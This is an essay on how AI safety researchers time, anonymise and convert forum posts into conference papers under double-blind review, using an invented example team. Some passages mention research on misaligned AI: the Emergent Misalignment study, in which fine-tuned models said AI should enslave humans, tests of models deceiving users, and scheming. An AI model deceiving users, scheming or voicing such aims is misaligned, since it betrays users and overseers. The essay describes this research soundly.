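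### What carries over to forum posts?

The survey figures from ICML and EC cover preprints that reviewers had seen by any route, so they probably include some first seen on a forum or social media. But they are averages over whole conferences. Some reviewers of safety papers might read the Alignment Forum every day and others never, so the share who have seen a particular post could be far above 20% or close to zero, depending on who reviews the paper.

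People also earn prestige differently on forums. Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous if they had published at least 100 papers, including three at earlier editions of the same conference. Someone with thousands of karma points on LessWrong may never have published a conference paper. A reviewer from the same community might trust that person's work, while one who considers the forums amateurish might judge it more harshly than if it had stayed anonymous. The experiments didn't test either reaction.

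Hiding the authors' names doesn't stop a forum post from affecting a review. Even a reviewer who wouldn't recognise the names may remember from the post's score and comments that people praised the work or found a flaw in it. A reviewer who remembers the comment about Moreau's missing control will probably check whether the paper includes one. That would help the team, which has since run the control, but a thread full of hostile comments could leave a reviewer sceptical from the start.

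It is therefore hard to predict whether a little-known team gains or loses by posting. Uchida's experiment suggests that students and people at less prestigious institutions do worse when reviewers see who they are, but the ICLR data from 2018 to 2022 show no sign that early preprints hurt authors outside the top institutions. Both could be true, because reviewers who recognize a team like Moreau's might judge it less favorably, while comments on its post might improve the paper.

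## How do safety researchers time, rewrite or delay their posts?

The two best-documented cases involve researchers who posted early. One pair published its main result on the Alignment Forum before submitting a paper to ICLR, and another team put its paper online 26 days into ICML's review period. Both papers were accepted. None of the three conferences requires authors to delay posting, so those who do are taking a voluntary precaution. Waiting for the first decision delays a post by 82 to 141 days, depending on the conference, and one rejection can extend the delay to more than seven months.

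### Posting before the deadline

A team that posts first gets comments while it can still change the paper. In the invented example, Moreau, Tanaka and Weiss learned this way that they were missing a control. But posting first also puts a team's names online while reviewers choose, read and discuss papers, and rival groups can start building on the result before the paper is finished.

Nanda and Lieberum posted *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* on 15 August 2022, before submitting the work for peer review. They used their own names and linked to a public code notebook. In grokking, a small neural network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly starts to solve examples it has never seen. Nanda and Lieberum analysed a network that had done this on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that the network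 represented the numbers as waves and combined them using trigonometric identities.

Some of the comments resembled referee reports. One reader was surprised that the post didn't discuss double descent, another case in which a model's performance on new data changes unexpectedly during training. Nanda replied that the two might be related but he was not convinced. Another reader argued that the sudden change was an artefact of the training algorithm, but retracted the argument in January 2023. A third noticed that the post described an error rate as low when it was high.

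The paper, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), appeared on arXiv on 12 January 2023, 150 days after the post. It had five authors, up from two on the post. Nanda and colleagues presented it as an oral at ICLR 2023, which ranked it in the top 25% of papers.

Those 150 days don't look like a delay to preserve anonymity. The result had been public under the authors' names since August, and Nanda had also tried to put the forum version on arXiv, whose moderators rejected it twice. The case shows that a prominent, named post need not prevent acceptance. It can't show how often early posting does harm, because a posted paper that was rejected is much less likely to become a well-known example.

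### Posting with the submission or during review

A team that posts its paper on the day it submits gives readers a complete version and avoids showing rivals unfinished work. But comments then arrive too late to improve the paper that reviewers read. NeurIPS doesn't accept a revised paper during review. ICLR does, but this year authors had to wait 41 days after the deadline, until the reviews came out on 5 November, to upload one. ICLR also lets reviewers ignore changes that make the paper significantly different from the original.

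Posting around the deadline may also make it harder to stay anonymous. ICLR collects abstracts a week before the full papers so that reviewers can use them to bid on papers. A reviewer who reads a forum post that week could see nearly the same abstract in the list of submissions a day later.

Other teams submit first and post during review. Betley, Tan and colleagues did this with *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the best-known safety results of 2025. They fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing insecure code without telling the user, and found that the models also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans.

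Lacoste-Julien's *ICML 2025 Call for Papers* (2024) gave 30 January 2025 as the deadline. Betley and colleagues published their LessWrong post on 25 February. It contained the paper's abstract and introduction, named all eight authors, and linked to a Twitter thread and a project website. The paper was later accepted at ICML, where they presented it as an oral and a spotlight poster under the same title as the post. They also presented it at an ICLR workshop.

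ICML's 2026 rules would have allowed all this publicity as long as the authors didn't describe the work as an ICML submission. Waiting for the decision would probably have delayed the publicity by about nine weeks, if the 2025 decisions came at roughly the same time of year as the 2026 ones. Reviewers could easily have come across the post, but the acceptance doesn't show whether any did or whether seeing it affected their scores.

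A more cautious team could post as soon as it receives its reviews. The reviewers would then have written their first assessments without seeing the post, although it could still influence the discussion and any score changes. At NeurIPS 2026, this would have meant a delay of 77 days, 64 fewer than waiting for the decision. No conference recommends this, but it seems sensible for a team that worries mainly about first impressions.

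### What does waiting for the decision cost?

The table counts the days from the full-paper deadline.

| Conference | Paper due | Reviews released | Decision | Days to reviews | Days to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | 24 September 2025 | 11 November 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 48 | 120 |
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 24 March 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 55 | 92 |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 22 July 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 77 | 141 |
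| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 41 | 82 |

The ICML review and decision dates come from an unofficial listing, *ICML 2026*. The ICLR 2026 dates are the ones ICLR published in advance. The wait can change a lot from year to year, since ICLR's 2027 schedule is 38 days shorter than its 2026 schedule.

ICLR has published two sets of dates for 2027. Its author guidelines give a deadline of 16 September and a decision date of 9 December, 84 days later. Its call for papers and home page give 25 September and 16 December. The later dates are almost certainly correct. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) offered authors automated feedback to help them fix problems before submitting, and it was available until 18 September, two days after the earlier deadline.

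A team whose paper is rejected has to decide whether to delay posting for another round of review. The next table shows the total delay, counted from the first submission deadline, if the team resubmits at the first opportunity.

| First submission | First decision | Second decision | Third decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML, January 2026 | 92 days | 239 days (NeurIPS) | 322 days (ICLR) |
| NeurIPS, May 2026 | 141 days | 224 days (ICLR) | 362 days (ICML) |
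| ICLR, September 2026 | 82 days | 220 days (ICML) | Depends on NeurIPS 2027 |

The NeurIPS row assumes that the team registers an abstract with ICLR before hearing from NeurIPS, as the deadlines require. The last step uses ICML's provisional decision date of 3 May 2027.

Some of this silence would achieve nothing, because ICLR publishes authors' names even on rejected papers. A team that goes from NeurIPS to ICLR can therefore keep its names off the work for at most 224 days. If ICLR rejects the paper, holding back a forum post until ICML decides would hide very little, because anyone could already find the paper with the names attached. For the same reason, a team that starts at ICLR gives up at most 82 days.

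ICLR's public reviews and anonymous citations also weaken the case for waiting to post, because the finding of a team that kept quiet to protect itself can circulate before the team gets credit for it.

Suppose a team waits to post a paper that has a 25% chance of acceptance at NeurIPS. If NeurIPS accepts it, the team waits 141 days. If not, the team submits to ICLR and waits 224 days in total, whatever ICLR decides. The average wait is 0.25 × 141 + 0.75 × 224, or about 203 days. The 25% is invented, but the average stays above 180 days even if the chance is 50%.

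Moreau's team posted on 14 April. If the team had waited for NeurIPS, readers would have seen the result 163 days later, or 246 days later if NeurIPS had rejected the paper and the team had then waited for ICLR. Nobody on the forum would have pointed out the missing control before the NeurIPS deadline either, so the team might have submitted a worse paper.

Newcomers can face a longer wait. If NeurIPS rejects two papers by the same group of newcomers, ICLR's submission limit lets them submit only one to ICLR, and they must hold the other for 120 days until ICML's deadline. ICLR admits that its limit may constrain junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that received poor reviews elsewhere.

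Authors who wait to post can still get some feedback in private. Andreas and colleagues describe a tool that uses Google's Gemini models to check papers for errors, unclear writing and weak experiments. At ICLR 2027, each author could use it on one paper and usually got a response within 12 hours. Reviewers never saw the results. When ICML offered an earlier version, 31% of survey respondents with experimental results said they ran new experiments because of it.

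That is a useful substitute for some forum comments. But the authors who answered may have been those who found the tool most helpful. Andreas and colleagues also warn that it sometimes flags correct statements as errors and misses real flaws. And it can't alert a team that another group is working on the same problem, as forum readers sometimes can.

### Has anyone said publicly that they waited?

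There are no known first-hand accounts from safety researchers who delayed a forum post to stay anonymous. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a researcher who holds back a post for four months has little reason to write about the delay afterwards, and a mention in a comment thread or private chat would be hard to find.

Nanda's later review of the grokking work is one of the more detailed public accounts of turning a forum post into a conference paper. Nanda found peer review and academic conventions "very tedious and irritating" and was grateful that Lawrence Chan, a co-author who had not been on the original post, did almost all of that work. Nanda didn't list lost time or having to keep quiet among the drawbacks, which makes sense because the post was public before the review began.

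The closest evidence on delay comes from Pranav and colleagues' survey of language-processing researchers. More than half of respondents promoted their papers only after acceptance, but some may have posted preprints earlier, and their answers don't show why they waited. They might have wanted to protect their anonymity or to make a single announcement once they had good news.

An early-career academic interviewed for the same study complained that ACL's old anonymity period "slowed down the progress of junior researchers". That wait was compulsory, so the complaint doesn't show that safety researchers choose to delay their posts.

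The survey also found that 40% of respondents thought other people's preprints got more attention than their own published work. The figure was 30% in the group of research areas that included safety and alignment. Like the survey's figures on early promotion, this one shows little about safety researchers in particular, because the group is small and mixed.

### Posting a short version and keeping the paper back

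Researchers who want to establish an early date for their work and get comments without releasing everything can post a summary, a single experiment or an interim report and save the full paper for later. Conjecture's interim report on sparse autoencoders comes close to this, although mostly different authors wrote the full paper.

A short post takes less time to write and reveals less of the work to rivals. It is also easier to treat as separate earlier work if the paper adds much more, as the sparse autoencoder paper did.

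Posting only a short summary does little to protect anonymity. If Moreau's team posted just 400 words saying that a pattern of internal activity predicts refusals, a reviewer who remembered the post could still recognise the paper. To prevent this, the team would have to omit the main finding, which would leave little to discuss.

A short version also gives readers less to check. A commenter can't notice a missing control if the post doesn't describe the experiment, and a rival may not accept a vague summary as proof that the team had the result first. The short version is most useful when the team wants help with one uncertain step, such as whether its statistical test is appropriate, and can ask about it without presenting the rest.

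The team behind the emergent misalignment paper released it in full at the same time as their LessWrong post. The post contained only an abstract and introduction, but the team used it to direct readers to the paper, so they weren't withholding any of the work.

### How does a post become a submission?

Turning a post into a paper can take longer than writing the post. One alignment researcher logged 89 hours converting a forum post into an arXiv paper, after spending perhaps 20 hours writing the original. A co-author put in another 20 to 60 hours. The co-author thought the extra writing, figures and citations improved the work, but the more scholarly style and the struggles with page margins did not. Moreau's team had 22 days between its post and the NeurIPS deadline, so 89 hours of work would take about four hours a day.

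Some of the changes are compulsory and others only make the authors harder to recognise or the paper easier to accept.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Remove authors' names from the paper and code | Required by all three conferences |
| Leave out references to the team's own public version | Required by ICLR and ICML; caution at NeurIPS |
| Keep the conference's name off the public version | Required by NeurIPS and ICML; caution at ICLR |
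| Discuss other people's related work | Expected by all three, with allowances for recent work |
| Add baselines | No general rule, but reviewers often ask for them |
| Change the title | Caution |
| Replace forum vocabulary | Habit |
| Delay the forum post | Caution |

The team should start a new document instead of editing a copy of the post, because a post refers to its authors in ways that are easy to miss. Besides the names at the top, Moreau's post has a phrase like "in my last post", a thank-you to a commenter and a graph hosted on Weiss's website. The team removes these and checks that the PDF's hidden author field is empty. They also replace any sentence that makes sense only to readers of the earlier discussion with a plain description of the method.

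The team then works out what the paper claims and what evidence each claim needs. ICML requires authors to support all their claims with reproducible experiments or sound theory. In a forum post, researchers can guess why a result holds and invite readers to argue with them, but in a paper the same guess might irritate a reviewer or take space from an experiment. Nanda said that ICLR made the grokking paper's writing, ideas and experiments much better, but that some of the more interesting speculation ended up in "appendix E".

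The next step is the related work section. Forum comments are a good place to start, since readers have often named the papers a reviewer would expect. The question about double descent under the grokking post could have become a paragraph on how the two phenomena differ. Turner's team did much the same for its activation steering post in response to criticism from readers.

A baseline is a simpler method used for comparison. Moreau's team claims that a model's internal activity predicts when it will refuse a request. A reviewer will want to know whether a basic classifier that reads only the request predicts refusals just as well. If it does, looking inside the model adds nothing to the prediction. The forum post might not have included this test, and it could easily be the most valuable thing the team adds.

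The paper also has to be much shorter than many posts. LessWrong estimated that the grokking post would take 43 minutes to read. In 2026, ICML allowed eight pages of main text, while NeurIPS and ICLR allowed nine. Authors can move details into appendices, but ICLR's reviewers don't have to read those, so the control experiment belongs in the main text. ICLR also requires a statement about the use of AI, and ICML requires one on the work's possible effects on society, but these don't count towards the page limit.

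Researchers need to translate forum vocabulary for readers new to the forum. Moreau's post might say that the model "knows" it is about to refuse, and might start with an "epistemic status", a note in which LessWrong authors say how confident they are. The paper would instead report how accurately the model's activity predicts refusals and state the uncertainty next to the relevant result. Removing the jargon also removes one sign that the authors come from the forum, though the topic and citations may still reveal it.

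If the team also wants to change the title, it should do so before registering the abstract. ICLR lets authors edit both until the full-paper deadline but rejects a submission if the edits make it read like a different paper. Its guidelines conflict on later title changes. One passage forbids them between the deadline and the end of the discussion, but the FAQ allows them during the rebuttal, which is part of that discussion. An author who wants to change the title during the rebuttal should ask the area chair.

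Giving a paper a new title makes the earlier forum post harder to find, but it doesn't change the post's date or whether it counts as prior work. A team also can't get around the dual-submission rules by renaming a paper it has already published at ICLR and sending it to ICML. The new title may not hide the post for long, either. The titles of the grokking post and paper both contain "grokking" and "mechanistic interpretability", so a search for the topic could find either. In a reply under the post, Nanda had also used the phrase "progress measures", which became the start of the paper's title.

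Code often takes the most care to anonymize. Copying a public repository and deleting the names from its main page isn't enough, because the commit history may still name the contributors. Moreau's team should copy the final files into an empty folder and search them, including any saved notebook outputs, for names, usernames, email addresses and identifying file paths, such as a home directory called "moreau". If the code downloads a model or dataset from an account in a team member's name, the team needs to supply that anonymously too. Someone who didn't write the code should then run the uploaded copy to check that it works and doesn't identify anyone.

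After a paper is accepted, its authors can link it and the forum post. The grokking post now starts with a note that directs readers to the "significantly updated version" published at ICLR. ICML also asks for a short plain-language summary of each accepted paper, and a team that began with a forum post may already have most of it written.

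## Should safety researchers put forum posts or conference papers first?

Researchers with a finished experimental result usually do best to post it first and submit it afterwards. All three conferences accept that order, and comments on the post can improve the paper. It is less clear whether the paper is worth the extra weeks of work, and people who have written both posts and papers still disagree about it. Most of their arguments would apply even if submissions weren't anonymous.

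### The case for writing the paper

In a 2023 post urging safety researchers to write for academic venues, David Krueger argued that those who talk only to their colleagues will never meet strangers who may have expertise they need. Krueger suggested that funders should make grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can follow and assess. More cynically, Krueger also argued that researchers who don't publish protect their position in their topic, because newcomers have to come and talk to them and nobody more skilled turns up to outdo them.

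Several readers disliked the remark about the moat. One pointed out that anybody can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. Another thought that posting without publishing makes it easier for academics to take an idea and collect the citations. Krueger replied that the moat could exist without anyone intending it.

David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, agreed with Krueger in the comments. Manheim complained that people write "sub-par forum posts" when a clearer version would help other safety researchers and could become a paper with little extra effort. Manheim also thought it was easy to mistake a result for progress when peer reviewers would quickly have shown that somebody else had already done the work.

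Some evidence supports that worry. Transformer reported in late 2025 that researchers in language processing were frustrated with newcomers to interpretability, who tended to reinvent existing methods because they didn't engage with mainstream academic venues. But forum readers can notice reinvented methods too. Within days of Turner's team posting its work on activation steering, critics asked for a fuller comparison with task arithmetic, well before conference reviewers could have.

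### The case for stopping at a post

The most detailed reply to Krueger came from an alignment researcher who works partly on neuroscience and had written no peer-reviewed alignment papers in two years of full-time work. This researcher distinguished between working things out, explaining them to other safety researchers, and explaining them to the wider machine learning community. A conference paper mainly helps with the last. The researcher estimated that, for some people, getting results into a conference would at least halve the time left for the other two, and it might also distort their choice of topic.

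The researcher added that a blog post written in machine learning terms takes far less time than a paper and might reach about as many people in the field. Conference papers can also struggle to find readers. The researcher had sometimes read a paper closely, contacted its author, and been told that they might be the first person to read it that closely, apart from the author's collaborators and referees.

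This seems right for someone who already has contacts, but less convincing for a stranger. A commenter who had shown forum articles to people in machine learning said some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others couldn't judge the work because it wasn't tied closely enough to code or mathematics. Another commenter, who worked in mainstream machine learning, often found research on LessWrong harder to understand than academic papers.

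The two sides also disagreed about incentives. One person replied that publication is a public good. Other people get most of the benefit of an author's work, so authors who consider only their own benefit will write too few papers. The neuroscience-minded researcher answered that papers bring jobs, grants and status whether or not they advance the field, which should lead people to write too many. Both could be true of different people. A doctoral student needs papers to get hired, while somebody living on a grant from a safety funder may not. Krueger wanted funders to push this second group to publish.

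Manheim and the researcher did agree on a compromise of putting a proper paper on arXiv and skipping the conference if necessary. Posting on arXiv has since become harder for newcomers. According to Library Learning Space (2026), an institutional email address used to be enough for a first submission, but since 21 January 2026 first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. The Decoder reports that arXiv's computer science section now accepts review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review. An author whose forum post mainly argues for what the field should do may therefore need a journal or conference to accept it before arXiv will.

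### How well do conferences review alignment work?

Alignment researchers have complained about conference reviews for years. *Review AI Alignment posts*, in which one of LessWrong's organisers invited people to write reviews of the site's 2021 alignment posts, prompted a long discussion of what was wrong with the existing options. One participant gave four reasons why alignment researchers avoid peer-reviewed venues:

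- They are slow, and a decision within four months counts as good.
- They have few reviewers who know alignment, so the reviews dwell on distractions.
- Many reviewers put in little effort.
- Many alignment researchers never learned to write the kind of paper that conferences accept, and a bad first experience puts them off.

The complaint about speed is valid, even though ICLR and ICML now take less than four months to review a paper, because authors also have to wait for a deadline. If NeurIPS keeps its May date in 2027, the gaps between the three conferences' deadlines will be 142, 119 and 104 days. A team that finishes on a random day of the year and submits to the next conference will wait on average about 62 days for the deadline and another 105 for the decision, or roughly five and a half months in total if the paper isn't rejected.

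It is harder to check whether reviewers lack expertise or effort. For its 2026 conference, ICLR relied on 18,054 reviewers, who wrote 76,139 reviews, or just over four each. Nobody could hand-pick specialists on that scale, but the totals don't show how well ICLR matched reviewers to safety papers. *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, assumes that most conference reviewers assess a paper's short-term relevance to machine learning and don't really consider the broader safety questions. If so, a reviewer could do a competent job and still miss what the authors most wanted checked.

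In the discussion of the LessWrong review, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that commenters there were good at engaging with the details of a post, or that most knew enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper. Shah expected forum reviews to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research was worth doing. Academic reviewers usually spend most of their effort on the details, which Shah found more useful.

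Some of the best feedback may come from private comments on drafts. According to the post calling for a journal, the only real peer review of such work happens in private Google documents that authors share with people they know. Shah also preferred to comment privately, and estimated that making those reviews public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because they would have to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds. This weakens the claim that posting on a forum brings expert discussion into the open. Sharing drafts privately can also undermine double-blind review, since experts who read a draft may later be asked to review the paper.

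### Does the Alignment Forum shut academics out?

*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a 2021 complaint by a doctoral student working on interpretability, challenges the view, common among Krueger's critics, that the forums were more open than academia. The student and Owen Shen had spent months writing a review of the field that summarised 70 papers. Shen could post it on the Alignment Forum because he was a member, but the student was not a member and so couldn't answer comments on their joint work.

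The student applied for membership twice in 2020 and once more before the review came out in April 2021, and never received a reply. Shen, who knew one of the moderators, asked on the student's behalf, and the student learned for the first time that the main route to membership was to post on LessWrong and wait for the moderators to notice. The student didn't want the review to appear only there, because an academic audience would see LessWrong as a site about rationality. After the review came out, a moderator declined to promote the student and said nobody was currently responsible for promotions.

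A moderator apologised and explained that the team used applications as background when choosing whom to invite, and did not answer them individually. Members can promote other people's work, so the moderator compared membership to a seat on a conference committee and said most people whose posts appeared on the forum weren't members. The inability to answer comments was a bug, which the moderator promised to fix. The moderator defended the high bar for membership by saying that almost all the researchers the team consulted when planning the forum had said they wouldn't take part in an open one.

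The student accepted much of this but still thought it had been easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it there than to get a post onto the Alignment Forum. The moderator disagreed, because anyone can post on LessWrong and get answers the same day, while few people outside academia can easily attend a conference. They were partly talking about different groups, since a doctoral student already knows how to submit a paper and an independent researcher may find the forum much easier.

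This is one person's experience from five years ago, and the forum now promises non-members who submit a post a decision within three days. The larger difference remains that conference reviewers are supposed to judge a paper without knowing who wrote it, whereas the Alignment Forum grants membership to people its moderators and members already trust. An academic who found the forum closed would therefore have had no anonymous way in. The moderators did consider the student's record and decided it fell short, though one admitted the team might have a blind spot about interpretability.

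### Is it fairer to post or to stay quiet?

Fairness is a reason both for and against posting first. If everyone posts, reviewers will recognise more of the well-known authors, and experiments suggest that recognition helps people who already have prestige. But waiting hurts newcomers most, because they may need a public result to find a collaborator or a job long before a conference decision.

The conferences leave this choice to the authors. Newcomers who want attention can post, and those who fear that reviewers will look down on an unknown name can wait. Waiting protects Moreau's team against prejudice, but a famous group with a similar paper can still post and benefit from being recognised. Only a rule that binds everybody could address that favouritism, and ACL gave up its version partly because critics thought it hurt junior researchers.

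If posting is optional and famous authors nearly always do it, reviewers might also infer that a paper with no public version came from somebody obscure. So far, a missing preprint is only weak evidence of this. In the ACL data for 2025, 47.8% of papers from the top 50 institutions had no early preprint, compared with 64.2% of papers from institutions ranked below 250. A missing preprint therefore raises the odds that a paper came from the lower group rather than the top one by only about a third.

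Some critics reject double-blind review altogether. In *Double-blind peer review is a bad idea*, a 2020 talk, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected to telling people from little-known organisations that they must hide their identity to be treated fairly. He also cited a finding by Blank that authors from outside academia did worse under double-blind review, and suggested that reviewers were making allowances for outsiders they could identify. If that happened in machine learning, an independent safety researcher might gain from being recognised. But the more recent experiment at the neuroscience conference Cosyne suggests that students and authors from less prestigious institutions do better under double-blind review, so it would be unwise to count on that advantage.

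People who do all their research in public can still submit to NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. They have to anonymise the submission and a copy of the code, which is tedious, but they can leave their earlier posts up. Lemire's most relevant argument is that working in public rules out double-blind venues. Lemire puts papers online, sometimes years before submitting them, and writes software in the open. Lemire anticipated the reply that such researchers could anonymise their work, and thought it treated openness as paperwork rather than as a way of working with other people. Lemire describes the nuisance fairly, but doesn't show that open researchers can't take part.

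Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who are planning the new alignment journal, have drawn a similar conclusion for a different reason. In the 2026 description of its policies, *An Alignment Journal* proposes telling reviewers who the authors are, because keeping that secret "seems hopeless" now that authors post preprints and language models can help identify them. This is too pessimistic about conferences as a whole, since reviewers at ICML 2021 had seen fewer than one in ten of the preprints they were asked about. But it may be about right for a small field whose experts all read the same forum.

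Posting first seems better for most newcomers. A reviewer might learn that the author is unknown, but any harm is uncertain and limited to one submission. A useful post can bring comments, contacts and a public date for the result, whatever the conference decides. Newcomers should still publish formally. Manheim's side of the 2023 argument stressed that people early in their careers struggle to be taken seriously without a formal publication record, especially if they have no doctorate.

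### Can a safety finding wait?

One argument for posting to a forum first is that some results lose their value within months. A test showing that a model deceives its users is most useful while people are still using that model, and the developer may replace it before NeurIPS decides whether to accept the paper.

Urgency is a strong reason not to hold back a post until the decision, but none of the three conferences asks authors to do that. A team can post on Monday and submit on Tuesday. Writing the paper can easily take more than two weeks of full-time work, but a team that posts first does that work after the warning is public. Urgency is therefore an argument against choosing to wait or writing the paper first, but not against double-blind review as these conferences practise it.

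The two could still clash over publicity. Researchers who believe they have found a serious danger may want journalists and officials to hear about it repeatedly, and NeurIPS might regard that as aggressive advertising. The researchers could also tell the affected company privately, which should cause no problem at any of the three. If the danger is serious enough, they should accept the risk to their paper.

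Posting on a forum doesn't always get results out faster. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed both papers and blog posts before the company released them. For researchers in that situation, their employer may cause more delay than the conference.

Publishing quickly also makes it easier to spread mistakes. Transformer cites a 2025 paper warning that research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the errors of ape-language research in the 1970s, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into what the animals did. A reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed in the Transformer comments that the field spends too little time rigorously checking its assumptions. But delay makes a result more reliable only if the authors use the time to get it checked, and a post that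 clearly states its uncertainty can bring in critics sooner.

Urgency can even be a reason to write papers. One participant in the debate over Krueger's post recalled that the community had planned to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right. "Now we are out of time so the time is right," the participant wrote, arguing that more people on LessWrong should get their work published. Someone who expects powerful AI within two years might decide that papers take too long, or that they should publish now because little time remains to persuade the people who read papers.

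### Have researchers changed their minds?

Practice seems to have moved towards Krueger's position, though clear examples of people publicly changing their minds are hard to find. About two years after Krueger's post appeared, a reader said its message was still neglected but saw "significant movement in this direction". *You should go to ML conferences*, a 2024 LessWrong post, counted about a third of ICML's best papers that year as relevant to safety or alignment. Its author guessed that conferences had two to three times as much useful work as LessWrong on the safety of systems like today's, although readers had to sift through more irrelevant material.

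When Transformer criticised the field's insularity in 2025, one commenter replied that most participants in MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, now publish at a main conference, and that the others do work academics don't find interesting. The commenter gave no figures. Another commenter thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe". If their attitude has changed, safety researchers can expect a better reception now than when many of them gave up on conferences.

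Shah may have moved in the other direction. The organiser who proposed the LessWrong review remembered Shah wanting a better review process for alignment. Shah didn't recall this but found it plausible, since the conversation was more than two years old. Shah now doubted that reviewers would catch what authors had missed.

In 2026, Riedel and MacKinlay criticised both options. They wrote that machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability and rely on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. They noted that researchers can distribute work online extremely quickly, but thought that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. They were most concerned about theoretical and conceptual research, which needs more careful checking than a blog post gets but often lacks the benchmark results that conference reviewers look for. A team with a clean experiment, like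 Moreau's, can post it and then submit it, but someone with a forty-page argument about the nature of agency may get little useful feedback from either audience.

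## Which venues avoid the conflict, and what do they give up?

A venue can avoid the conflict by no longer hiding authors' names from reviewers. The Alignment Journal, which opened to everyone in October 2026, has done this, and the Proceedings of ILIAD also lets authors publish their work openly first. But newcomers lose the protection of anonymity at such venues, and neither of these two wants most experimental papers. Other venues hide the names for part or all of the review, which protects newcomers better, but a reviewer can still recognise a forum post.

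### Reviewing work that is already public

ILIAD is a series of conferences on the mathematics of AI alignment. About 120 people attended the first, in 2024, and its organisers then started the *Proceedings of ILIAD* to connect the Alignment Forum with academia. The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months, far longer than NeurIPS takes to review a paper. The organisers called the delay "silly". They had randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. But they received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and thought the overall quality was good.

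For the second issue, in 2025, the organisers aimed to finish reviews within two months. Authors could publish their work anywhere before or after submission, if they told the editors where it had already appeared and didn't send it to another journal at the same time. The organisers planned to post manuscripts publicly during review and let anyone submit an unsolicited review. They planned to keep reviewers anonymous at first, but did not mention hiding authors' names.

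Authors could also submit a paper in the Alignment Forum's format, and the editors would convert it after acceptance. That could save much of the work of turning a post into a paper.

The organisers describe the *Proceedings of ILIAD* as non-archival, but other venues don't have to agree. ICLR and ICML exempt workshop papers only if the workshop has no published proceedings, and ILIAD calls its publication "Proceedings". An author who hopes to send the same paper to either conference later should ask the program chairs first.

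*The Alignment Journal* began with a small number of invited papers. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that it was open for submissions, as planned. Authors can now submit at any time and in any format.

The Alignment Journal requires authors to post a preprint with their names on it to arXiv, SSRN, ECCC, PhilPapers or PsyArXiv. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum doesn't meet this requirement, but it shouldn't make a paper ineligible either, because the journal's restrictions on earlier publication concern other journals, conferences and workshops.

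This could be awkward for newcomers, since arXiv now requires first-time authors to find an endorser. The journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the relevant repository doesn't accept, which should help with position papers. It states no exception for people who can't find an endorser, so they would have to use another repository or write to the editors.

Unlike the ILIAD proceedings, the journal is archival. It still considers papers that have appeared in a more limited form at a conference or workshop, if the new version adds something substantial, such as new theoretical results. Adding proofs omitted from the conference paper isn't enough. A researcher could therefore post an idea on a forum, present it at a workshop and later send a much deeper version to the journal.

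The founders had already decided against hiding authors' names, which they thought "seems hopeless in the age of preprints and LLM-assisted author inference". The requirement for a named preprint would make hiding them pointless anyway.

Reviewers stay anonymous during the review, and their discussion with the authors is confidential. Before it opened, the Alignment Journal proposed publishing reviewers' names by default once it accepted a paper, though editors could make exceptions. If it rejected the paper, the reviewers would remain anonymous, but the authors could make the discussion public.

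Each accepted paper also comes with a "reviewer abstract", since renamed a review summary, in which a reviewer explains what the paper does and where it is weak. ILIAD tried this in 2025. One reviewer described a result about random neural networks as "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though still useful. Another warned that a paper on decision theory had dense formalism and relied on strong assumptions. A reader learns much more from this than from a conference's acceptance decision or a forum post's karma. If the authors object to the summary and can't agree on changes, they can withdraw the paper.

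### What do unknown authors lose?

Little-known authors cannot choose to stay anonymous at the Alignment Journal, because they must publish a named version before submitting. Nothing in the journal's design clearly prevents the bias against less established authors that the Cosyne experiment found. Paying reviewers and publishing their names might make them more careful, but nobody has tested whether it makes them fairer.

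People who post under a pseudonym on LessWrong also risk having readers connect it to their real name, as they do at ICLR.

Authors' names may also affect who offers to review a paper. The Alignment Journal lists papers under review on its homepage and invites researchers to volunteer as reviewers. The list shows titles and abstracts without authors, but anyone can find the authors by searching for the preprint. Bidders in the WSDM experiment modestly favoured prestigious institutions. If volunteers do the same, a paper by an unknown author could wait longer for reviewers. The journal's editors also plan to recruit reviewers themselves, which can reduce this problem.

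Another drawback of the public list is that readers can infer a paper was rejected or withdrawn if it disappears from the list and is never published. The founders noted that some machine learning conferences already make rejections public, and said most feedback on this part of the plan had been positive. Visible rejections are still a change for mathematicians and philosophers whose usual journals reject papers in private.

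Under named review, a reviewer who finds an earlier forum post with the same result can see that the same people wrote the post and the paper. The authors don't have to explain the overlap while staying anonymous, and they are unlikely to be mistakenly accused of plagiarism.

### Hiding names for only part of the process

ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference, tried a compromise in 2023. Reviewers first submitted a review of each paper without seeing the authors' names. ITCS then revealed the names and let the reviewers change what they had written. Nihar Shah analysed the results in *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (2023).

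Most reviewers said they neither knew nor could guess who had written the papers they were reviewing. After submitting their first reviews, reviewers changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews and their stated level of expertise in 3.8%. Changes in score were only very weakly related to the rank of the authors' institutions, and the relationship was not statistically significant. In a survey with 200 responses, a large majority wanted some form of anonymity, and respondents liked the compromise.

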